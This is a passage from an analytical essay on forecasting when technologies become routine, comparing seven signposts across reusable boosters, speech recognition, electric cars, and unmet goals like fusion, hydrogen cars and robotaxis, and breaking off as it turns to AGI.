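Some people object that government subsidies and regulation created the market and that the technology has not really won. The best evidence comes from places that withdrew support. The United States ended its tax credits for electric cars after September 2025, and sales in the last quarter of that year were 45% lower than a year earlier. Some buyers had hurried to beat the deadline, which exaggerates the fall. But New Zealand's sales dropped by 70% in 2024 after it removed a discount, and they only stabilised the following year. Canada's fell by more than 30% in 2025, partly for the same reason. The reverse happened in Europe, where sales had stagnated but rose by more than 30% after stricter emission limits took effect in 2025.

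The best evidence on the other side comes from California in the 1990s. A determined regulator imposed a binding rule and people liked the car on offer, but the regulator still could not create a market because batteries were too heavy, expensive and short-lived. More recently, electric cars made up less than 3% of sales in Japan in 2025, even though the country subsidises them, because its carmakers concentrated on hybrids and many people live in flats with nowhere to charge.

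Price is the other reason to credit technology. In China, 70% of the battery-only cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than the average conventional car. The comparison favors electric cars a little because many of those sold there are small, but McKerracher also reports that electric cars have reached price parity in almost all Chinese vehicle segments. Chinese buyers still received a trade-in payment worth about $2,750, and manufacturers had years of state support. But that subsidy made good cars somewhat cheaper, whereas California's mandate was an attempt to sell cars that cost too much and had too little range.

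The cost curve suggests that the two explanations are hard to separate, because subsidised sales add to cumulative production and so make later batteries cheaper. Suppose that only one in eight of today's electric cars would exist without government support. The industry would be three doublings of cumulative production behind, and at an 18% learning rate a battery pack would cost about $190 per kWh instead of $104, adding more than $4,000 to the cost of a car with a 50 kWh battery. There would be about 10 million electric cars, as there were at the end of 2020. On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, policy brought the market forward by about five years. The true figure could be much larger, since higher prices would also have slowed growth in every later year.

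## Which signs appeared before all three arrivals?

Reusable rockets, speech recognition and electric cars have little in common as engineering, but three of the seven signs compared here clearly appeared before each came into routine use: a working demonstration, an incomplete product that people chose to buy, and rivals who put their own money into the same approach. A fourth sign, a component that another industry had improved, was decisive for electric cars, important for speech recognition and minor for reusable rockets. But for speech recognition and electric cars, most of these signs appeared too early to help much in predicting when routine use would begin.

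### Earlier work on precursors

Forecasters have collected signs of this kind for more than fifty years. In *Evaluating Signals of Technological Change*, published in the Harvard Business Review in 1970, the business professor James Bright argued that an innovation becomes visible in stages, first in writing and then in larger and more expensive working versions, long before most people use it. A company could therefore choose in advance which events to watch for.

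The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) separates signposts, which are events, from "measurements of interest", which are numbers that forecasters follow continuously. It also advises them to check whether a number's rate of change is itself changing. The report divides a technology's life into six stages: a theory, a laboratory prototype, funding for further development, sales to early adopters, mass-market acceptance and obsolescence. Many technologies falter at the funding stage.

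The Council lists five signposts. Four describe the technology or market that a newcomer might displace: the old technology has stopped improving, its makers keep refining the qualities that customers have always valued, it costs more and does more than customers need, or only experts and rich people can use it. The fifth is a new application that depends on a single critical technology, which gives people a reason to look for a substitute.

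Some of these signs were present in the three cases. Launch companies were selling expensive rockets to governments, and the older speech recognisers had almost stopped improving before neural networks replaced part of them. But lead-acid batteries were a known weakness of electric cars for most of a century before anything better reached the mass market. Faults in an old technology create demand for a replacement, but they don't show that one is ready. The seven signposts below therefore all concern the new technology.

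In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in the last third of the twentieth century. He advised looking for sustained trends in underlying technologies, where better performance makes more complex uses possible and falling costs allow more people to contribute. The first and third signposts below are versions of this advice.

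### Seven signposts and their dates

Each definition has a cut-off, so that an observer could have checked it at the time.

1. Agreed measure: independent groups or sellers report results on the same scale, and the results have improved for at least five years.
2. Working demonstration: one machine performs the full function, at any scale or cost.
3. Borrowed component: a part that the technology needs is in mass production for other buyers, who pay for its improvement.
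4. Interim product: customers choose to buy a version that does less than the full goal. Products that exist only because a regulator requires them do not count.
5. Explained near-misses: at least three attempts within five years fall just short, each for a specific reason that the developers can name and then correct.
6. Change in objections: informed critics stop saying that the goal is technically out of reach and start saying that it will lose money.
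7. Rivals' money: at least one serious competitor spends its own funds on the same technical approach.

The table gives the year each signpost first met its definition and the lead time from then until routine use. The lead times end in 2021 for boosters, 2015–2021 for speech recognition and 2025 for electric cars.

| Signpost | Boosters | Speech recognition | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Missing | 1992 (23–29 years) | 2015 (10 years) |
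| Working demonstration | 2015 (6 years) | 1976 (39–45 years) | 1880s (about 140 years) |
| Borrowed component | 1970s, minor (about 45 years) | 1980s (30–40 years) | 1991 (34 years) |
| Interim product | By 2013 (8 years) | By 1979 (36–42 years) | 2008 (17 years) |
| Explained near-misses | 2015 (6 years) | Missing | 2012 (13 years) |
| Change in objections | 2012 (9 years) | No clear change | No change |
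| Rivals' money | 2015 (6 years) | 1997 (18–24 years) | 2010 (15 years) |

Several entries could move by years under a slightly different definition. The agreed measure for electric cars is BloombergNEF's survey of battery pack prices, which began in 2010 and so had a five-year record by 2015. Lithium-ion cell prices had been falling since 1991, but the figures for that whole period were reconstructed later. The interim product dates from 2008, when Tesla began selling the Roadster, although people also bought electric cars in 1900. The near-misses are the Nissan Leaf, which had too little range for most families, and the Roadster and Model S, which cost too much.

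The borrowed component is the personal computer in speech recognition and the grid fin in boosters. Missiles and guided bombs had used grid fins since the 1970s, according to IEEE Spectrum, but there is little reason to think that a lack of fins had kept boosters from landing.

A more basic weakness of the table is that all seven signposts were drawn from the successes, so it is unsurprising that they fit fairly well. The National Research Council says that understanding why technologies did not have the effect their creators hoped for can be just as important as understanding the successes.

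### The missing signs

Booster landing had no agreed measure that improved smoothly over decades. The nearest candidate is the price of putting a kilogram into orbit, but that doesn't measure whether a booster can land. From 2013, outsiders could follow SpaceX's attempts and see about two years of crashes and partial successes. A forecaster who trusted only long trend lines would have had nothing to extrapolate and would have missed the fastest of the three arrivals.

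Speech recognition had no near-misses like SpaceX's. A booster either lands or crashes, and engineers can often trace a crash to one part, whereas a recogniser gets some words right and others wrong for many small reasons. The shared tests showed which methods failed less often but did not explain each failure.

Only the booster case shows a shift from technical objections to economic ones. The National Academies committee of 2012 accepted that engineers could build a reusable booster but doubted the business case, and SpaceX's competitors later also argued about cost. Pierce, by contrast, made both kinds of objection to speech recognition in the same letter, and a Bell Labs researcher was still making the technical one eight years before Dragon's dictation program went on sale.

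Thousands of people had driven electric cars by 1900, so nobody needed to be persuaded that the cars could work. The objections were about price, range and battery life, and they were much the same in 1912 as in 2000. Objections about cost can evidently last for most of a century, so they do not mean that arrival is close. They are still more useful than claims of impossibility because people can quantify them, as the battery panel of 2000 did.

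### Early signs and late signs

A working demonstration shows that a goal is possible but gives very little indication of when it will be met. Harpy recognised connected sentences about 40 years before ordinary people relied on speech recognition. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes one of his own contributions to robotics, which took thirty years to start becoming practical.

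Interim products have the same limitation. The factory workers who called out "pass" or "fail" to a machine in the 1970s were a real market, but it could have remained the only one. Such products matter more for timing when their revenue funds work on the full goal, as revenue from SpaceX's commercial launches did. The companies that sold dictation software in the 1990s did not fund the neural networks that later transformed the field.

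Progress can suddenly resume after a long wait because components borrowed from other products improve whether or not anyone believes in the goal. But these components usually start out far from good enough. Electric cars became routine 34 years after Sony sold its first lithium-ion cells. Robots now benefit from borrowed components too. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, lists cameras, satellite-navigation chips and motion sensors from smartphones, motors and batteries from electric scooters, and $3 processors from household appliances. Yet he expects the hands of working robots to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

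An agreed measure can give an actual date, provided that people also know what value would be good enough. If a price P falls by a fraction r each year, the number of years until it reaches a target T is

ln(P/T) / −ln(1 − r).

In 2010, batteries cost $1,474 per kWh (in 2025 dollars). An observer that year predicting when the price would reach $100 would have gotten very different dates depending on the assumed rate of decline.

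| Annual fall in price | Years to reach $100 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 2031 |
| 16% | 15 | 2025 |
| 20% | 12 | 2022 |

The price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 12% a year on average from 1991 to 2018, and the price of car packs fell by about 16% a year from 2010 to 2025. Either rate would have been a reasonable guess in 2010, and the two give forecast dates six years apart. That is a wide margin for a carmaker planning a factory, but a much better forecast than any of the other signs could have given. In 2010 the National Research Council recommended a similar approach, saying that forecasters should compare the price and performance of batteries with the cost of petrol.

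Speech recognition had a good measure but no single target, because each task needs a different accuracy. The Council's advice to watch for a change in the rate of improvement would have worked better here. Switchboard error rates fell by roughly 11% a year from the mid-1990s to 2004, barely changed for the rest of the decade, and then fell by about 14% a year until 2017. Someone following the scores could have noticed the change by about 2012, three to nine years before routine use. Moore and Marxer's surveys of specialists would have been a worse guide.

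Very few signs came within about five years of routine use. For boosters, the third failure with a known cause came eight months before the first successful landing, so near-misses were the best short-range sign in the only case where they were clear. But that landing still came six years before routine use. In speech recognition, competing companies' investment first appeared in 1997, when IBM and Dragon were both selling continuous dictation programs, but routine use did not soon follow. A second, much larger wave of investment, from Apple's Siri in 2011 to its competitors in 2014, came one to ten years before routine use.

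The last signs to appear are hard to separate from the arrival itself. SpaceX flew a used booster for a paying customer in 2017, four years before the arrival date used here, and electric cars had about 4% of the world market in 2020. Both were early parts of what forecasters were trying to predict. Spending by rivals is also hard to separate from arrival, because the test for whether a goal has been met includes competitors matching it.

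Looking at the signposts together helps somewhat. For boosters, every signpost that ever appeared was present by 2015, six years before routine use. The same was true for electric cars by 2015, ten years before routine use, and for speech recognition by 1997, at least 18 and perhaps 24 years before. But at least one signpost never appeared in each case, so an observer could not have known that no more were coming.

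### Brooks's rule

Rodney Brooks's rule relies mainly on whether people already have experience with versions of the technology in wide use. Brooks first published it on his blog on 1 January 2018, when he called electric cars and reusable rockets simply "easy". He softened this slightly in the later magazine version.

SpaceX had already launched five rockets on used boosters before Brooks published the rule, so the fairest way to test it on this case is to apply it at an earlier date, using his own evidence. The Germans built 5,200 V-2 rockets in the 1940s. Rolls-Royce showed in the 1950s that a machine could land softly on jet thrust, the lunar module landed on a rocket engine in 1969, and grid fins were in use in the 1970s. Almost all of his evidence except the DC-X was therefore available by about 1980. An observer who applied the rule then would have expected reusable boosters fairly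 soon, but the first landing came 35 years later.

Electric cars show a similar pattern. Brooks points out that carmakers had a century of experience with brakes, seats, steering and windscreen wipers, so most of the car did not have to change. But an engineer could have made the same list of solved problems in 1950. Most of the wait was for good batteries, which Brooks mentions only in passing.

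Brooks does not discuss speech recognition, but his rule would probably have put it among the easier goals by the late 1990s, when doctors and lawyers were using dictation software and developers were gradually improving it. That would have been correct, though the goal took about two more decades to meet and required more than gradual improvement.

So the rule classifies all three goals correctly, but much too early to help with timing. It is also vague about what counts as a version of the technology. If any large liquid-fuelled rocket counts as a version of a reusable one, the rule was satisfied by the 1960s. If only a booster that lands counts, the technology existed only in prototypes in 2014, so under the rule it was still distant, even though its first landing was a year away.

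Brooks never claimed the rule was very precise, and he gives an example where it got the timing wrong. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996. It was ready to use and the old system was running out of addresses, so by his own criteria he would have expected universal adoption by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6's share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on where people measured it.

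### How his dated predictions fared

In the same blog post, Brooks made dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that they had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored another seven early, which left 19 open, none with a date before 2030.

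The format makes a good score easier to get. Only nine of the 43 entries in the original tables include a date by which something must happen. Nearly all the others are predictions that an event will happen no earlier than a certain year, or not before 2050, so they count as correct even if it never happens.

Electric cars show that a prediction can be correct and still give a poor idea of what will happen. In 2018 Brooks wrote that they would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and some readers thought him far too pessimistic. He has now marked the prediction as correct, because battery-only cars made up less than 8.5% of sales in 2025, but he also says that 2027 was probably wildly optimistic. The prediction covered only the United States, where electric cars have spread much more slowly than in China. Brooks's explanation is that each country chooses whether to electrify. In Norway,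 his example, 89% of new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric.

His predictions with deadlines have a mixed record. He expected an American rocket to carry people into orbit by 2021, and SpaceX did this in 2020. He expected a second company to follow by 2022, but Boeing took until June 2024. He expected space tourists to be making short flights above the atmosphere more than once a week by 2026. That became impossible in January, when Blue Origin suspended its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon.

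The most doubtful score concerns driverless taxis. Brooks predicted that, before 2032, no driverless service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked. By the start of 2025 he agreed that Waymo, Google's sister company, ran a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this. He does not count it, partly because remote staff help the cars out of difficulties. A power cut in December 2025 supports his point. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, and they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked junctions.

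Even so, passengers can hire a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. In mid-2026 Brooks decided to count remotely assisted cars when scoring a different prediction, that such services would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. If he also counted them for the 2032 prediction, he would probably have to mark it about eight years too pessimistic.

Brooks still did much better than the people he was arguing with. His scorecard lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none has come true, although his strict definition of self-driving also affects that count.

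The scorecards therefore support his general claim that new technology spreads more slowly than its promoters expect. They are a weak test of whether his rule can identify goals that will soon be met, because he made only two predictions about electric cars, both of them earliest dates, and none about the Falcon 9. The Falcon 9 best fits the optimistic half of his rule, but he admits that its growth surprised him. By his count, its total launches rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the end of 2025, or nearly 40% a year.

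Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically needs 20 years or more to spread after it becomes a well-engineered product, and hardware takes longer. A technology has to be used at scale for over 50 years to reshape the economy. He treats hype as a separate, much faster process, and thinks that many bad predictions come from applying the speed of one process to another.

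Speech recognition took 19 to 25 years from the first commercial product for continuous speech, which fits the estimate for software well. Electric cars took about 17 years from the Roadster, somewhat faster than he would expect for hardware. Boosters took only about four years from the first paid reflight, probably because very few people had to change what they were doing. SpaceX built, flew and repaired the boosters itself, and customers could buy a launch much as before. Electric cars needed new factories, public chargers and tens of millions of willing buyers.

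## Did the same signs appear before goals that are still unmet?

A sign that appears before every success is useless to a forecaster if it also appears before every failure. What matters is how much more often it appears before success than before continued failure. This number is called the likelihood ratio:

P(sign | success) / P(sign | continued failure).

Suppose a sign appeared before 8 of 10 goals that engineers met within the next ten years, and before 4 of 10 goals that they were still pursuing ten years later. The sign was twice as common before the goals that were met (0.8/0.4 = 2), so a forecaster who sees it should double the odds of success. Odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) become 2 to 4 (a 33% chance). If the sign had appeared before 8 of the 10 unmet goals, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should stay at 20%. The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the first example, the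 sign was missing before 2 of the met goals and 6 of the unmet ones, so its absence cuts the odds to a third of what they were, which leaves about an 8% chance.

The unmet goals considered here are rockets that reach orbit in a single stage, hydrogen cars, fusion power and robotaxis. The first two are the closest comparisons, because single-stage rockets were an alternative to reusable boosters and hydrogen cars were an alternative to battery cars. Robotaxis are a doubtful example of an unmet goal, because their use has grown quickly since 2024.

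### Single-stage rockets

In the 1990s NASA hoped to build a reusable rocket with a single stage, so that nobody would have to reassemble it between flights. Smithsonian Magazine says this promised the best economics of any design. Lockheed Martin built the X-33 for NASA to test the technology for such a rocket, called VentureStar. The X-33 was meant to take off vertically without a crew and climb as high as 50 miles. NASA planned seven days between flights and hoped to show that two were enough.

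The difficulty comes from the rocket equation, which gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its propellant:

Δv = v · ln(m₀/m₁).

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.3 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burned with oxygen, the best fuel in ordinary use, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. So m₀/m₁ has to be e^(9.3/4.4), or about 8.3, which means propellant makes up 88% of the rocket's mass at lift-off. The remaining 12% has to include the tanks, engines, wings, heat protection and payload.

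If the empty rocket weighs 10% of the lift-off mass, about 2% is left for the payload. If it ends up a tenth heavier than planned, at 11%, the payload falls by half, and at 12% there is practically none.

This is why the X-33 had light composite fuel tanks. During a test in November 1999, the surface of one tank separated and the tank failed, according to a government auditor's testimony, *Statement of Allen Li before the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics*. NASA and Lockheed Martin agreed to use heavier aluminium instead. On 1 March 2001, NASA announced that the $1.3 billion programme would get no money from the agency's new launch initiative. A senior official told SpaceNews that NASA would look at less revolutionary ideas, such as vehicles that drop stages on the way up.

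That April, Ivan Bekey, a former NASA director, told Congress that the X-33 had to keep its composite tanks because its main purpose was to fly new technology. NASA had already withdrawn its funding, so his testimony at most made a rescue less likely, though NASASpaceflight's *X-33/VentureStar* (2006) calls it the final blow. He did have a point, because flights with metal tanks would have left VentureStar's weight problem unsolved.

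The 12% limit doesn't apply to a returning booster because it never goes to orbit. In a 100-tonne rocket with two stages that use the same fuel and each supply half the speed, each stage has to finish its burn with about 35% of its starting mass, instead of 12%. If each stage's hardware weighs 10% of that stage's starting mass, the payload is 6.1 tonnes, compared with 2.1 for the single-stage rocket. Adding 5 tonnes of legs, fins and landing propellant to the booster lowers the payload to 4.9 tonnes, so each extra tonne on the booster reduces the payload by only a quarter of a tonne. On a single-stage rocket, an extra tonne reduces the payload by a full tonne because it has to go all the way to orbit.

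The single-stage rocket showed almost none of the seven signposts. No vehicle has ever reached orbit that way, and nobody sold a lesser version. The closest match was some private investment, from Lockheed Martin and from the start-up Rotary Rocket, which flew a test vehicle at low altitude in 1999. The Falcon 9 in 2015 was clearly different, but in 2000 the reusable booster had no demonstration, product or run of near-misses either. An observer could not have told the two ideas apart in 2000 from the signs alone, although the rocket equation already favoured the booster.

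### Hydrogen cars

A hydrogen car is an electric car that makes its own electricity. Its fuel cell combines hydrogen from a tank with oxygen from the air, and the only exhaust is water. In the mid-2010s, hydrogen looked like a good answer to the battery car's main faults, short range and slow charging. Toyota's Mirai, which went on sale in Japan in December 2014, had an official American range of 312 miles and took about five minutes to fill. A Nissan Leaf of the same year could go 84 miles.

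Sales of hydrogen vehicles have stayed tiny. They peaked at 20,704 worldwide in 2022, according to Hydrogen Industry Leaders' *Global Hydrogen Car Sales Plunge 27% in First Half of 2025*, and fell to about 12,900 in 2024. They recovered to 16,011 in 2025, but drivers bought more than 1,200 electric cars for each hydrogen vehicle sold that year. Nearly half of those hydrogen vehicles were Chinese commercial vehicles, according to electrive's *Global H₂ vehicle sales rise by nearly 25%* (2026), and many of these sold in a rush in December, before a tax exemption and a round of city trials ended.

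SNE Research's *Global FCEV Sales Reach 4,643 Units in H1 2026, Up 13.0% YoY* (2026) shows that sales of hydrogen vehicles have become concentrated in one country. South Korea bought 71% of the vehicles sold in the first half of 2026, mostly a new version of Hyundai's Nexo, while Europe bought 14. SNE Research expects hydrogen to be used in long-distance and heavy commercial transport rather than in ordinary cars. Toyota, which did the most to promote hydrogen cars, sold fewer of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to Argus Media.

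Cost explains most of this. A hydrogen car needs two to three times as much electricity per mile as a battery car, because making, compressing and converting the hydrogen all waste energy. It also needs hydrogen stations, and the world had just over 1,100 of them at the end of 2024, compared with more than five million public charging points. Many battery cars also charge at home. Addington (2026) puts the cost of a hydrogen station in Japan at about 500 million yen ($3.3 million) and mentions a Tokyo operator who serves five buses a day but needs at least ten to break even. Toyota's hydrogen car, the Mirai, starts at 7.41 million yen in Japan, while small electric cars start at around 2 million.

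Hydrogen cars are an awkward case for the signposts because they showed quite a few of them. General Motors drove a fuel-cell van in 1966. Customers could choose to buy the Mirai, although with large subsidies, and Hyundai, Honda and others spent their own money on rival models. The objections also changed. In the early 2000s, critics said that fuel cells wore out too quickly and that hydrogen took up too much space, but once the cars were on sale, critics mainly objected to the price of fuel and the shortage of stations.

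The US Department of Energy's estimate of the cost per kilowatt of a fuel-cell system fell by more than half between 2006 and the mid-2010s. But the estimate was based on factories making 500,000 systems a year, about 30 times the number of fuel-cell vehicles sold in 2025. The battery prices in BloombergNEF's survey, by contrast, came from actual purchases. It seems fair to count this sign as half met for hydrogen cars.

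Hydrogen cars also partly show the sign of borrowed components. They use motors and electronics developed for other electric vehicles, but those parts weren't holding them back. Fuel cells, unlike batteries, had no mass market in laptops.

### Fusion power

A fusion plant would release energy by forcing together the nuclei of light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The fuel has to be hot enough and dense enough, and it has to hold its heat for long enough. Physicists multiply these three quantities to get the triple product, which has been the field's main measure of progress for decades.

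The triple product rose fast in tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot fuel in a magnetic field. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists 2.0 × 10^16 keV·s/m³ for the Soviet T-3 in 1969 and 7.9 × 10^20 for Princeton's TFTR in 1995. That is a roughly 40,000-fold increase in 26 years, or a doubling about every 20 months. According to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), tokamak researchers liked to point out that they were keeping pace with computer chips.

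The triple product then stopped rising. That paper puts the peak at about 2000, in a Japanese machine, with a value twice TFTR's, but in both accounts tokamaks have set no record since. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should reach 7.4 × 10^21. Someone who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected that value by about 2001, but Wurzel and Hsu give 2039 as ITER's projected date. The rise probably stopped mainly because each record needed a bigger machine, whose cost the triple product does not include. After the 1990s, governments agreed to pay for only one much larger tokamak.

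The measure also has a technical weakness. Density and confinement time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for fuel that is too cool. The American experiment MagLIF has passed 10^21, more than TFTR reached, with fuel at a fraction of the temperature a reactor needs.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California instead fires 192 laser beams at a target holding a peppercorn-sized fuel capsule. Researchers there had been trying since 2009 to get more energy out of a target than the lasers put in, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). In August 2021 they got out about 70% as much energy as the lasers put in, and in December 2022 they succeeded, with 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light. The record is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a gain of 4.13, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory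 (2026) dates to 7 April 2025.

Passing this point, known as scientific break-even, is a long way from generating power. NIF draws very roughly 300 MJ from the grid for each shot, and the record shot released 8.6 MJ, about 3% of that. This energy was heat, which a power station could turn into about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, enough to drive an electric car four miles. NIF is used mainly for nuclear weapons research. Its director reported in February that damage to the optics had forced staff to limit the laser to 1.9 MJ during repairs (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). An upgrade meant to produce more than 30 MJ is due in 2032 if it is funded.

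Private companies promise power sooner. According to Realtid's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, the American company Helion plans to open a fusion plant in 2028 to supply Microsoft, although no company yet runs one that generates electricity continuously on a large scale. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, near Boston, is building a compact tokamak called SPARC, which it said in 2021 would show a net energy gain by 2025. Centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* now puts that gain in 2027 and a 400-megawatt power plant in the first half of the 2030s.

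SPARC depends on stronger magnets, which allow a smaller machine to hold the fuel. Outside physicists who reviewed the early design worried most about the magnets. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) has since tested 13 of the main magnets with consistent results. He works for the company, but investors also seem persuaded. Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reports its latest funding round, in July.

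Fusion power therefore clearly shows two of the signs, the agreed measure and rivals' money. If a working demonstration means producing more electricity than the plant uses, fusion has not had one. It also has no interim product, and critics still make technical objections. The new magnets are at most partly a borrowed component. The Japanese company Fujikura spent more than 30 years developing the superconducting tape inside them, but Commonwealth Fusion's order for over 10,000 kilometres of tape has led Fujikura to expand its factory. Fusion companies mostly have to pay for their own magnets, whereas laptop buyers funded the development of the electric car's battery.

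### Robotaxis

By the end of 2018, robotaxis had clearly shown four of the seven signs. Waymo had carried some passengers around the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat. Car buyers were paying for partial versions such as Tesla's Autopilot. The computer chips came from the video game industry and the cameras from the phone industry. General Motors, Ford and Uber had each committed large sums.

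Self-driving cars get half a mark for the agreed measure. California required companies to report how often a test driver had to take over, and Waymo's figure improved from about 1,250 miles between interventions in 2015 to about 11,000 in 2018. But each company largely decided for itself which interventions to report, and four years is slightly too short to meet the definition.

The promised dates for self-driving cars were badly wrong. In March 2018 Waymo announced plans to add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years, enough for a million rides a day. Ford stopped funding its self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

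Waymo kept going and has since grown quickly. It provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, according to the journalist Claire Yubin Oh. In early December it was operating in 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Its 500,000 rides a week are still only a fourteenth of the million a day in the 2018 plan. Waymo again hopes to have 20,000 cars, this time by the end of 2027 (UA.News, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*).

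Waymo's growth has been harder to judge since the spring. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) set a target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November the company still reported only "over half a million". FutureSearch estimates the number at 550,000 to 700,000, based partly on a large increase in the miles the cars drive. Mileage overstates the business, though, because nearly half of Waymo's California miles from July to September had no rider aboard. Its California rides did reach a record 1.53 million in September, 50% more than a year before. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also calculates that remote staff helped a car about 4 times per 100 rides.

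Waymo's safety record is good so far. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The comparison is Waymo's own, but it covers 271 million miles.

Some long-known problems with self-driving cars persist. In a 2018 article for IEEE Spectrum, Brooks listed temporary signs at road works among the situations that would trouble them. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. Six days later, the state banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

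It is debatable whether robotaxis are still an unmet goal. Many people in San Francisco and Phoenix rely on them, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are trying to match Waymo. But people in most cities cannot hire one, and a regulator has just taken away part of the service. If robotaxis become routine around 2028, that will be ten years after most of the signs appeared, the same lead time as for electric cars. The signs would then have correctly indicated that robotaxis were coming, but anyone who invested expecting them within two years would have lost a lot of money.

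The signs were also a better guide than Brooks's rule in one respect. In 2018 Brooks classed both robotaxis and fusion as very hard problems, but robotaxis had twice as many clear signs as fusion and have since moved much further towards routine use.

### Scores for all seven goals

The table counts a sign if it appeared before the technology was in routine use or, for unmet goals, if it has appeared so far. The exception is robotaxis, which are scored as of the end of 2018, when the industry was promising that they would arrive soon.

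| Signpost | Boosters | Speech | Electric cars | Single-stage rockets | Hydrogen cars | Fusion | Robotaxis (2018) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | 1.2 |
| Working demonstration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1.6 |
| Borrowed component | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | 1.7 |
| Interim product | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1.6 |
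| Explained near-misses | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | 3.6 |
| Change in objections | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1.2 |
| Rivals' money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.1 |

In these ratios, "partly" counts as half. Each group also includes two imaginary goals, one with the sign and one without, so that a zero in such a small sample does not produce an infinite ratio. For near-misses, this gives 3 out of 5 among the goals that were met and 1 out of 6 among the others, or 0.6/0.17.

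Investment by rivals barely distinguishes the goals that were met from those that are still unmet. Companies have put billions into hydrogen, fusion and robotaxis, and competitors can all be wrong at the same time. Having an agreed measure of progress is not much better as a sign in this sample. The definition requires only five years of progress at some point, so fusion fully meets it with the triple product, which stopped rising in the 1990s. A stricter definition would require the measure to include cost and to be still improving. That would exclude fusion, but it is easy to find a definition that fits after seeing which goals failed.

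Checking for working demonstrations and interim products rules out some hopeless cases, such as the single-stage rocket, but does little to distinguish hydrogen cars from battery cars. Checking for a borrowed component distinguishes them better if we count only the part that was holding the goal back. That part was the battery for battery cars, and the fuel cell with its hydrogen supply for hydrogen cars.

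Explained near-misses have the highest ratio, well above the others. They also fit NIF, whose best shot before break-even came 16 months earlier. But the definition makes this sign look better than it is, because a near-miss counts only if the developers could correct its cause, and nobody can be sure of that until they have done it. Speech recognition also succeeded without any explained near-misses, so their absence is only weak evidence that a goal approached in small steps will not be met.

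Seven goals are too few to prove more than very little. Two of the three goals that were met had explained near-misses, and none of the four unmet goals did. If near-misses had nothing to do with success, the two goals that had them would both be among the three successes one time in seven. With seven signs, it would not be surprising for one to do that well by chance. Even a sign present in all three successes and absent from all four unmet goals would occur by chance one time in 35. The ratios also depend on single judgements. Counting robotaxis as a goal that was met would lower the ratio for near-misses from 3.6 to 2.5 and raise the ratio for working demonstrations from 1.6 to 2.1.

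The false starts add a few more cases, but they are not independent of the successes that followed. General Motors' EV1 worked, and Toyota had a competing electric car on the road, but both companies were responding to a regulator and neither had a good enough battery. Dictation software was in a much stronger position because it had every sign that speech recognition would ever show.

A working demonstration, an interim product and investment by rivals clearly appeared before all three goals were met. The same signs had appeared together for electric cars by 1900, dictation software by 1997, hydrogen cars by about 2015 and robotaxis by 2018, but none of these came into routine use within the next eight years.

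## Which of these signs does AI show now?

AGI has to cover virtually every cognitive task, so a system that outperforms mathematicians but cannot tell which research idea is worth a month of work would not qualify. Most of the evidence about current AI comes from programming, mathematics and AI research, because testers can check many of the answers in these fields and AI companies keep records of their own staff's work. Strong results like these may therefore make AGI look closer than it is.

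### Measures that keep rising

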